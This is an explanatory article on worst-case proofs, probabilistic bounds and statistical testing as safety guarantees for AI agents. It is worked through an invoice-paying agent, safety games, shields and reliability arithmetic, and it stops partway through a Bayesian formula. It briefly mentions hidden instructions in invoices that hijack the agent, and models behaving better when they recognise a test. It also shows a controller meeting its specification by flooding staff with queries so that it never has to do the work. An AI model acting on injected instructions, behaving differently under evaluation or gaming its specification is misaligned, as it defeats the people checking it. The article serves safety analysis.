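# Choosing between worst-case and probabilistic guarantees for advanced AI systems

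## What do worst-case and probabilistic guarantees promise?

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will avoid some kind of harm, together with the grounds for believing it. There are two main kinds. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the system meets a stated requirement whatever happens around it, as long as certain assumptions hold. A probabilistic guarantee is a bound on how likely the system is to break the requirement, given a model of how its surroundings behave. A statistical bound is closely related to a probabilistic guarantee. To get one, testers run the system many times, count the failures and infer a limit on the failure rate.

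The choice between worst-case and probabilistic guarantees matters for AI because companies now let AI agents send messages, run code and spend money with little supervision. Whoever is responsible for such an agent has to decide which kind of guarantee to ask for. A worst-case proof needs a very precise requirement and usually covers fewer cases than the phrase "every case" suggests, so it may not be better than a guarantee that failure is unlikely.

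### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares them with the company's orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. The finance staff keep a list of bank accounts that a person has checked and approved. Two of the many possible failures will serve as examples. Hazard A is a payment to an account that no person has approved. Hazard B is a payment of the wrong amount to an approved account.

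A fraudster could cause Hazard A by sending a convincing invoice with new bank details, or by hiding instructions in the document that the agent then follows. Hazard B will more often have an ordinary cause, such as a smudged scan or a credit note that nobody entered.

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, though safety engineers often define the word more narrowly. In slides on a hazard analysis method called STPA, Thomas (2013) describes a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. Losses include property damage and failed missions as well as deaths and injuries, so misdirected money counts as a loss. Under this definition, a hazard can occur without causing a loss. For example, a payment to an unapproved account is a hazard even if the account turns out to belong to the right supplier,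 who had changed banks.

The environment is everything the agent interacts with but does not control, including suppliers, fraudsters, the mail server, the bank and the company's own staff. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. For hazard A, the specification can be a single rule that the agent must never send a payment instruction for an account missing from the approved list. A simple program can check this before each payment. Hazard B is more difficult because the right amount depends on contracts, deliveries and discounts, some of which may be missing from the records the agent can read.

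An assumption is a condition on the environment or the system that a guarantee depends on. For example, any guarantee about hazard A assumes that only authorised staff can edit the list. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) counts such assumptions as part of the specification. Keeping assumptions separate from requirements is clearer, because the company can demand that its agent meet a requirement but can only hope, or check, that the environment meets an assumption.

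### Three views of the environment

A designer can handle the possibility that the agent will meet a forged invoice in three ways: plan for every possible invoice without estimating how likely a forgery is, assign a probability to meeting one, or examine a sample of real invoices. These three views of the environment can lead to different decisions about the same system.

*Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) explains two of these guarantees with the example of a commuter choosing how to get to work. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The car takes one minute to get going and then 20, 30 or 70 minutes, depending on traffic, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The train gets the commuter to work in 37 minutes if it is on time, which happens with probability 0.9. If it is late, it arrives within the next three minutes with probability 0.9, and otherwise the commuter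 keeps waiting.

One view treats the environment as an opponent. The commuter picks a means of transport, and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst traffic and delays that the model allows, however unlikely they are. If the commuter has an important meeting in an hour, the car is too risky because heavy traffic would stretch the trip to 71 minutes, and the train is too risky because the adversary can delay it forever. That leaves the bicycle. Randour uses the adversary to find a plan that works in every case the model permits. Computer scientists call this set-up a two-player zero-sum game, and reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that wins it.

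Another view treats the environment as a random process with known probabilities. Its standard form is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model in which the system chooses actions and chance decides what follows. An MDP consists of

- a set of states *S*, one of which is the starting state;
- a set of actions *A*, some or all of which are available in a given state;
- a transition function δ, which gives, for each state *s* and each action *a* available there, the probability of every possible next state;
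- often, a weight *w* on each action, which records its cost or duration.

A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. Once the designer fixes a strategy, only chance determines what happens, so an event such as "the commuter arrives late" has a definite probability. *Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) links this to the first view by describing an MDP as basically a game in which the second player follows a fixed strategy.

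This changes which option is best for the commuter. The car takes 1 + (0.2 × 20) + (0.7 × 30) + (0.1 × 70) = 33 minutes on average, 12 fewer than the bicycle. Someone who wants to arrive within 40 minutes at least 95% of the time should take the train and wait out any delay, because they will then arrive in time on 99% of trips. Each of the three means of transport is best by one reasonable criterion, even though the town and the timetable are the same.

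In the game, the mere possibility of an endless delay is enough to rule out the train. In the MDP, an endless delay has probability zero, so it has no effect on any average or percentage.

The last view treats the environment as an unknown source of data, with no limits or probabilities specified in advance. The company runs the agent on a batch of past invoices, counts its mistakes and infers how it will do on future invoices. This requires the least prior knowledge, but it needs a link between past and future invoices. There is no such link under the opponent view, because an environment that may do anything within its limits may also change its behavior at any moment. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) concludes that past observations are then useless.

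A designer can combine worst-case and probabilistic assumptions in one model. The software tool in *TEMPEST* (2021) allows some inputs to be adversarial and others random, and the resulting controller is designed for the worst case of the adversarial inputs and the average case of the random ones. This approach seems to suit an invoice agent, because the sender of an invoice may be a criminal, while the scanner is just unreliable.

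### Three forms of claim

Each view of the environment goes with its own form of claim.

| Kind of guarantee | General form | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | For every allowed environment, no violation | Whatever arrives by email, no payment goes to an account missing from the approved list |
| Probabilistic guarantee | Probability of violation at most *p* under model *M* | If bad scans and odd layouts occur at the rates in *M*, a payment has the wrong amount with probability at most *p* |
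| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, failure rate at most *p* on inputs like those tested | After a trial on a sample of last year's invoices, with 95% confidence the agent gets at most a share *p* of similar invoices wrong |

The worst-case claim contains no number, so a reader cannot learn from it how likely the assumptions are to fail or how bad the results would be if they did. The claim also describes a mathematical model of the system. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system", so a programming error in implementing the model can undo the proof's practical value. Finally, the claim covers only what the specification requires, and an agent that never paid anybody would meet the specification for hazard A.

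The probabilistic claim needs a unit for *p*, per payment or per year, because one wrong payment in a million is a good rate for a firm with ten suppliers but a poor one for a large bank. The claim also depends on *M*. If *M* assumes that one invoice in ten thousand is forged, the bound is of little use in the week when a criminal gang starts targeting the company. Even if *M* is exactly right, a disaster with a low probability can still happen on any given day. Bruyère and colleagues make this point about methods that limit risk in MDPs, which make bad outcomes rare but don't rule them out.

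The statistical claim gives a bound *p* on the failure rate and a confidence level, which people often misread. 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above *p*, a result as good as the one observed would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below *p*. Calculating that chance requires a prior belief about the agent. How small *p* can be depends on the number of trials.

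The words "like those tested" are also ambiguous, because the company's result could concern last year's invoices or invoices in general. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between two quantities that evaluators of AI models tend to treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions from which the test questions were drawn. The 95% intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for chance in the selection of test questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy.

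Even the wider population includes only cases similar to the test, and an AI system may behave differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the AI company's own models, lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test, may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate in tests is a poor guide to its failure rate in real use, however many tests are run.

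### How wide is a worst case?

A worst-case guarantee covers every case that its assumptions allow, but no others. In reactive synthesis, the usual requirement is that if the environment meets the assumptions, then the system meets its specification. This implication is true whenever its first half is false, so once the environment breaks an assumption, the controller can do anything and still count as correct. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) calls the basic goal "Be Correct!", which is the only one of its goals that traditional synthesis achieves. It adds others that a sensible designer would also want, such as "Never Give Up!", which means continuing to try to meet the specification where success is possible but not certain.

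Designers often can't drop the assumptions about the environment, because without them no controller could meet the guarantee. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* gives the example of a robot that shares a workspace with a human. The human can always step into the robot's lane, so no program can guarantee that the robot finishes its job unless the designer assumes some limit on what the human will do.

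For the invoice agent, a proof about hazard A might assume that only finance staff can edit the approved list, that every payment passes through the check, and that the bank credits the account number it receives. If a fraudster telephones a clerk and talks her into approving a false account, the money is lost even though every assumption holds and the specification is met. The proof is sound, but the specification has a gap because it requires only that a person approved the account, not that it belongs to a real supplier. If the fraudster had instead broken into the server and edited the list directly, the gap would have been in the assumptions. In both cases, somebody has to judge how likely the gap is to matter, because the proof doesn't establish that.

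### The probability of harm and confidence in the argument

Engineers in high-risk industries set out such judgements in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that developers should build the safety case from the start of development and keep updating it until the system is retired, and they criticise much of the work on advanced AI for treating it as a justification that the developer writes just before release.

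A safety case argues for a top-level claim, for example that the risk from using the system is acceptable. The probability of harm is part of that claim, and it is different from the degree of belief that the argument supports the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this degree of belief to a weather forecaster's record. A forecast of sun is a statement about tomorrow. If such forecasts have proved right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and it would still be a separate figure if the forecast itself were "a 70% chance of sun".

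A developer can trade the strength of a safety claim against confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues contrast a very strong claim, that a system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker one, that the probability of losses above a certain size is at most some percentage. The strong claim is more valuable if it is true, but the argument for it will probably deserve less confidence. Which choice leaves people safer depends on both the strength of each claim and the confidence its argument deserves.

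A proof does not remove this second kind of doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, allows absolute claims, such as that a system has no faults, and treats confidence in them as a separate, subjective probability. For hazard A, that confidence would have to reflect the chance of a mistaken assumption or an error in the code. It is different from the "95% confidence" in a statistical bound, which accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the possibility that next year's invoices will look different.

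Confidence in an argument also falls quickly as more parts have to hold. Barrett and colleagues studied a small fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component, and they doubt that developers can reach such levels where the components involve judgements about the future. Their result applies to arguments in which every part is necessary and independent of the others. Several separate arguments for the same claim might support greater confidence.

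A review published in May 2026 shows how the two probabilities can differ. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research and development was very low. METR agreed, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including the results of its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

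## How does reactive synthesis guarantee behaviour against every environment?

Engineers can get a worst-case guarantee by writing a controller and then proving that it meets the specification. With reactive synthesis, an algorithm builds the controller from the specification instead. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, synthesis produces either a strategy that meets the specification in every run or evidence that no such strategy exists. That evidence is useful too, because designers can learn from it that they have asked for too much before anybody starts building.

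### From Church's problem to temporal logic

The logician Alonzo Church posed the reactive synthesis problem in 1957. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) describes the task as building a program that meets a given specification, or showing that none exists. The programs are reactive, which means that they read an input, produce an output and repeat this forever, as a thermostat or an agent that pays invoices does.

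A reactive program must choose each output before it knows later inputs. Robert McNaughton observed in 1966 that this makes the problem a game, and *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007) describes the game as having infinitely many rounds. In each round, one player picks 0 or 1, and the other player sees the choice and answers with 0 or 1. The specification defines which pairs of endless sequences count as a win for the answering player, and a correct program is a winning strategy for that player.

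In 1969 Büchi and Landweber proved that a computer can always work out who wins and how. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) outlines their method. The method starts with an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the moves one by one and tracks whether they satisfy the specification. It then turns the automaton into the board for a game, which an algorithm solves.

Early work wrote specifications in a mathematical logic that few engineers use. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is closer to the way people state requirements. It adds a few terms about time to "and", "or" and "not":

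- G *p*, "always *p*", means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
- F *p*, "eventually *p*", means that *p* is true now or at some later step.
- X *p*, "next *p*", means that *p* is true at the next step.

These terms combine. For example, G(invoice → F settled) means that whenever an invoice arrives, somebody eventually settles it.

"Always avoid unapproved accounts" is a safety requirement, because a violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. Safety requirements can be more complicated than a ban on a single event. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. If an agent must eventually pay, no finite record can prove that it has failed, because it might still pay tomorrow. This is called a liveness requirement, and adding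 a deadline turns it into a safety requirement.

In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied synthesis from LTL specifications, again as a two-player game.

### Solving a safety game

Safety requirements lead to the simplest games. A safety game has a finite set of states, some of which are bad. In some states the system chooses the next move, and in others the environment does. The system wins if play never enters a bad state.

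Avoiding bad states one move ahead isn't enough. Alshiekh and colleagues imagine a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so the controller must avoid every state in which it is already too late to brake. An algorithm can find all such states by working backwards:

1. Mark the bad states.
2. Mark each state where the environment moves and at least one of its moves leads to a marked state. Also mark each state where the system moves and all of its moves lead to marked states.
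3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The algorithm must stop because there are only finitely many states to mark. From any marked state, the environment can force play into a bad state within a limited number of moves. From an unmarked state, the environment cannot move to a marked state, and the system can always move to another unmarked state. The system can therefore stay among the unmarked states forever, and these states form the winning region.

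Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, express the same idea as an equation. If φ is the set of states that are not bad, the winning region *W* is the largest set for which

*W* = φ ∩ { *s* : there is an action *a* such that every state *s′* that can follow *a* is in *W* }.

"There is" applies to the system's actions, and "every" applies to the environment's responses. The system therefore needs only one good action, but that action has to work for every response.

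### A game for the invoice agent

Checking the approved list before each payment seems to be enough to prevent hazard A, a payment to an account that no person has approved. But suppose that a little time passes between the check and the moment the payment leaves, and that staff can revoke an approval in between. The specification has two rules:

- Always, if a payment leaves, the account is on the list at that moment.
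- Always, if an invoice arrives from an account on the list, the agent orders payment at its next turn.

Without the second rule, an agent could win by never paying anybody. To keep the game small, we assume that the agent handles one invoice at a time and that no account joins the list while it is handling one.

| State | Who moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Idle (start) | Environment | Send an invoice from a listed account → Listed; send one from an unlisted account → Unlisted |
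| Listed | Agent | Order payment → Sending; refuse → Neglected |
| Unlisted | Agent | Order payment → Mispaid; refuse → Idle |
| Sending | Environment | Leave the list alone → Idle; revoke the approval → Mispaid |
| Mispaid (bad) | Nobody | The payment has left for an account that is not on the list |
| Neglected (bad) | Nobody | The agent has refused an invoice from a listed account |

The algorithm begins by marking Mispaid and Neglected. Each pass then uses only the marks from earlier passes.

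- Pass 1 marks Sending, because the environment can revoke the approval.
- Pass 2 marks Listed, because ordering payment leads to Sending and refusing leads to Neglected.
- Pass 3 marks Idle, because the environment can send an invoice from a listed account.
- Pass 4 marks Unlisted, because ordering payment leads to Mispaid and refusing leads to Idle.

Every state is now marked, including the starting state, so no controller can guarantee both rules, which means the specification is unrealizable. The marks also show how the environment wins. It sends an invoice from a listed account, waits for the agent to order payment and then revokes the approval.

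A second check doesn't help if there is still a gap after it. Relaxing the deadline so that the agent only has to order payment eventually doesn't help either, because the environment can wait to revoke the approval until the agent orders payment. In practice the finance staff aren't trying to defeat the agent, and a revocation in those few seconds might happen once in ten years. But the game contains no probabilities, so a rare revocation counts as much as a common one.

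Now suppose the company changes its software so that a revocation takes effect only when no payment is on its way. The environment loses its "revoke" move in Sending. The staff can still revoke approvals while the agent is idle, and later invoices from those accounts lead to Unlisted. When the algorithm runs again, it marks the two bad states and no others. Sending leads only to Idle, the agent can order payment in Listed and refuse in Unlisted, and both moves from Idle lead to unmarked states. The specification is now realizable by a controller that pays if the account is on the list and refuses otherwise.

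Under this assumption, if the staff discover a fraud while a payment is on its way, their revocation comes too late to stop it. The payment still meets the specification, because the account was formally on the list when the money left.

Algorithms can also search for assumptions that make a specification realizable. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes a method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann that finds them by removing as few environment moves as possible from the game. The smallest assumption isn't always unique or sensible. In the invoice game, removing the "revoke" move from Sending is enough, but so is removing the move from Idle to Listed, which would mean assuming that no approved supplier ever sends an invoice.

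### What synthesis costs

The time needed to solve a safety game grows only in proportion to the number of states and moves. Turning an LTL specification into a game can take far longer. *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) attributes the long running time of Pnueli and Rosner's method to two translations. The first turns the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states for the same input. The second turns this into a deterministic automaton, which has only one next state for each input. Each translation can increase the size exponentially, so for a formula of length *n* the total time can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and a 309-digit number for *n* = 10.

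Pnueli and Rosner showed that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem solvable in doubly exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some of those problems have no singly exponential algorithm, so no algorithm can solve LTL synthesis in singly exponential time for all formulas.

This lower bound for LTL synthesis is unconditional, meaning that it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It is therefore unaffected by OpenAI's refutation in October 2026 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other hardness results depended. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2 to the power *cn* for *n* variables, where *c* is some positive constant. In *The Exponential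 Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow lists results derived from the hypothesis, such as limits on how quickly an algorithm can find a group of mutually connected points in a network. Those results have lost their support, although Fortnow notes that they may still be true.

Designers can often avoid the most demanding computations by using only part of LTL. One popular fragment is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". In GR(1), the assumptions and guarantees consist of starting conditions, rules about single steps, and events that must keep happening. Algorithms for GR(1) take time polynomial in the number of states. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* says the fragment is expressive enough for many important properties.

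Even polynomial time can be too long, because each yes-or-no variable added to the model can double the number of states. A model with 20 such variables can have about a million states, and one with 40 can have about a trillion. The modeller therefore has to leave out most of the world.

### When the assumptions fail

Synthesis usually ensures only that the guarantees hold if the assumptions do, so it puts no limits on the controller once an assumption fails. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If too many arrive, a synthesized controller may stop serving all of them, even if it could have handled most of them, because the specification doesn't treat this as worse than ignoring one plane.

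Worse, the controller may cause the assumption to fail. The same paper compares this to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player shortly before the end.

In the paper's formal example, a controller must grant every request at the next step, provided that two assumptions hold. The first is that requests keep coming forever, and the second is that after each request the environment waits for a grant before making another. If the controller never grants anything, either the requests stop, which violates the first assumption, or the environment makes another request without waiting, which violates the second. The controller therefore counts as correct, because the specification requires grants only if both assumptions hold.

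The invoice agent could do something similar. Suppose its specification is that if staff answer every query within a day, it will process every invoice within a week. The agent could send the staff ten thousand queries so that they miss their deadline, and it would then meet its specification without processing any invoices. The synthesis algorithm may return such a controller unless the designer rules it out.

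*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, by Bloem and three co-authors, reviews several repairs. One is already part of GR(1) synthesis, where the system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out the controller that never grants a request, because that controller breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks an assumption. But if the guarantee is only that each request eventually gets a grant, no finite delay breaks it, so the requirement no longer rules out this controller.

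Another repair is to check that the environment can meet the assumptions whatever the system does. A designer can do this by swapping the two players' roles and asking whether the assumptions are realizable. The assumption about staff queries would fail this check, because enough queries will overwhelm any finance department. However, Bloem and co-authors consider this condition rather strong, and many reasonable assumptions depend on some cooperation from the system.

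Other methods are designed to limit the damage after an assumption fails. A *k*-resilient controller keeps its guarantees through up to *k* violations of the safety assumptions, if it then gets enough time to recover. Another method compares the environment's behaviour with a strategy that would defeat the controller, and alerts a human operator several steps before a possible failure. This might suit an invoice agent better than a car, because the agent can usually wait for an answer. Bloem and co-authors found that every method they reviewed fell short in at least one respect. For example, the methods for robust synthesis still optimise for a hostile environment, so their controllers may do less than they could in a friendly one.

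Most environments aren't opponents. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) calls a fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction". The paper accepts that the abstraction is sound, since a strategy that works against an opponent works against any environment, but notes that the method may find no solution, or an overcautious one, when considering the environment's goal would have led to a good one. It proposes that each player rule out dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well against every strategy the other player might use, and better against at least one. In one of the paper's small games, the system only has to achieve its goal if the environment achieves its own, so it can meet this requirement by moving to a dead end where neither does. This strategy is dominated, because the system can instead take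 a path on which both might succeed.

Nayak's doctoral thesis, *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), argues that existing methods often make assumptions that restrict the environment too much, and so produce conservative designs that can safely accommodate less than they should. Nayak calls an assumption permissive if it allows all the cooperative behaviour that would let the controller meet its specification. In the invoice game, a permissive assumption would forbid only the revocation of approval in Sending. It couldn't forbid approved suppliers from sending invoices, because the agent can pay those invoices correctly if nobody revokes the approval at the wrong moment.

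Nayak extends the idea to systems with several components, using a negotiation procedure that adjusts the components' assumptions and guarantees until they are compatible. The thesis applies this to robots that work with people, cooperate where possible, and ask for help only when they need it. This models an office better than treating the agent and the staff as permanent opponents, but somebody still has to check that people behave as the assumptions require.

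### Shields around learned systems

Nobody can write a complete specification for reading invoices, so synthesis can't build the whole agent, but it can build a shield, a component that blocks or replaces a learned system's action when it could lead to a violation. Designers can then train the rest of the system however they like.

Alshiekh and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called a policy. Punishing unsafe actions during training makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out. Brorholt and colleagues trained a policy to keep a ball bouncing, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest. The policy was close to optimal on average but still unsafe.

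To compute a shield, the designer needs a safety specification and a rough model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. The abstraction must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more. An algorithm combines the specification and the abstraction into a safety game and computes the winning region *W* by marking states backwards. When the game is in state *g* and the shield observes an input *l*, it allows the actions

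{ *a* : the state that follows *g*, *l* and *a* is in *W* }.

The shield can remove unsafe actions from the policy's options before the policy chooses, or it can replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this with a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The policy tries to save energy, but it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, because nobody knows this exactly. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, enough to bring a tank at 94 litres to its limit. It therefore acts several seconds before any overflow, and it needs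 no information about the heater.

A short proof shows that a shield is safe. If the specification is realizable, play starts in *W*. From any state in *W*, whatever input the environment chooses, at least one action keeps play in *W*. The shield allows only such actions, so play never leaves *W*, which contains no bad states. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it applies equally to a simple table and a neural network that nobody understands. It also holds during training, when the policy may still be trying actions at random.

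A similar argument shows that the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Any action the shield blocks would lead to a state outside *W*, from which the environment can force a violation whatever the policy does next. A policy that takes such an action is therefore unsafe in at least one environment that the abstraction allows, so a policy that is safe in all of those environments never tries a blocked action.

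This result depends on the words "that the abstraction allows". If a policy is safe in the real environment but not in every environment that fits a rough model of it, the shield will block some of the policy's actions. In the tank example, the shield forbids closing the valve in one state because the water might run out, even though the level might stay the same. With a more precise model, the shield would allow more actions, but the game would usually be larger.

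For the invoice agent, a shield could enforce only the rule that no payment goes to an unlisted account. A fraudster might use hidden instructions to get the agent to order such a payment, but the shield would block it. The company would probably leave out the rule that the agent must pay every invoice from a listed account, because a shield enforcing it would force the agent to pay invoices with obvious mistakes. The assumption about revocations would still be essential, because if staff could revoke an approval while a payment was on its way, any payment might break the rule and the shield would have to block them all.

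The environment may also do something the abstraction doesn't allow. The game counts this as a win for the system, so the proof no longer applies from that point on. For complicated physical systems, even computing which states can follow an action may be impossible. Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimated the possible next states by running simulations from a sample of points in each region of the state space. The samples might miss a dangerous case, so the researchers could not prove that the resulting shields were safe and relied instead on statistical evidence from further tests.

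## How low a failure rate can testing and statistics establish?

Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields because they couldn't prove them safe. A company would also have to rely on testing for hazard B, a payment of the wrong amount to an approved account, because no simple rule gives the right amount for every invoice. It could run the agent on old invoices whose correct amounts it knows and count the mistakes. Its conclusions would depend on the number of invoices and on how closely the test resembles the agent's real work.

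### The limit after a clean test

Suppose the agent gets each invoice wrong with the same probability *p*, whatever happens with the others. The chance that it gets *n* invoices in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have a chance of only 5%, so it is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

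*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. If the agent makes mistakes in the test, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n* after one mistake and 6.3/*n* after two.

A test on 30,000 invoices without a mistake gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the error rate. If the company pays a million invoices a year, that limit allows up to 100 wrong payments a year. The real number could be much lower, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one wrong payment a year, the company would need three million test invoices without a mistake, and someone would have to establish the right amount for each.

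### How small risks add up

If the chance of a mistake on each invoice is *p*, the chance of at least one mistake over *N* invoices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 1% for 100 invoices, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.99% for 100,000. The formula also applies to the steps of a single task. An agent that takes 50 steps to process an invoice, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious slip at each, will get about one invoice in 200 wrong. Running more copies of the agent also makes a mistake more likely. A thousand similar companies using it will together see as many mistakes in a day as one of them would see in almost three years.

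The company might want a 95% chance of a year without a wrong payment. With a million invoices a year, *p* could then be at most about 1 in 19.5 million. By the rule of three, establishing this with 95% confidence would take 58 million error-free test invoices. For any period, the error-free test has to be about 58 times as long as the period it is meant to cover.

Sums like these are why engineers ask for failure rates that look absurdly low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, one critical system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, Littlewood and Strigini don't find the requirement unreasonable.

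### Testing for one failure in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. Their example system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission, so it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait an average of 114 years. One failure is too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

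Engineers normally fix the bugs that tests reveal, and reliability growth models use the record of failures and fixes to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the requirement would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

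Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood says the cautious policy is to treat the repaired program as new and count only failure-free operation since the last fix. This rule is severe for AI developers because retraining a model can change its behaviour on many inputs at once.

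An invoice agent can be tested faster than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing for the same requirement would take 1.32 years. Few real-time systems are like this, but a company can run thousands of copies of an invoice agent at once, much faster than real invoices arrive. The company is more likely to run out of test cases than time. At a million invoices a year, a test on 58 million would use up 58 years of its records.

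Some industrial standards include targets based on the same arithmetic. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. An annex to its seventh part gives the amount of failure-free experience that would qualify existing software for each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the figures, which for 95% confidence are:

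| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

Each target is 3 divided by the stricter end of the range. A "demand" is an occasion on which a safety system has to act, for example by shutting down a reactor. Such systems act rarely, so testers can simulate enough demands to reach a useful limit. For a system that runs continuously, testing one copy to SIL 4 would take about 340,000 years.

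Engineers ran a large test of this kind on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, but only after the reactor had its licence. Littlewood recounts that the tests during licensing were intensive but weren't statistically representative of real demands, so experts had to weigh them informally against other evidence, such as an analysis of the code. They decided that the evidence supported a rate of 10⁻³ failures per demand, but not the 10⁻⁴ originally required. A review of the plant's wider safety case found that 10⁻³ was enough.

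### What prior evidence can add

Nobody starts a test knowing nothing about the system. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with test results, to see how much other knowledge can help. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

( (*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*) )ᵃ,

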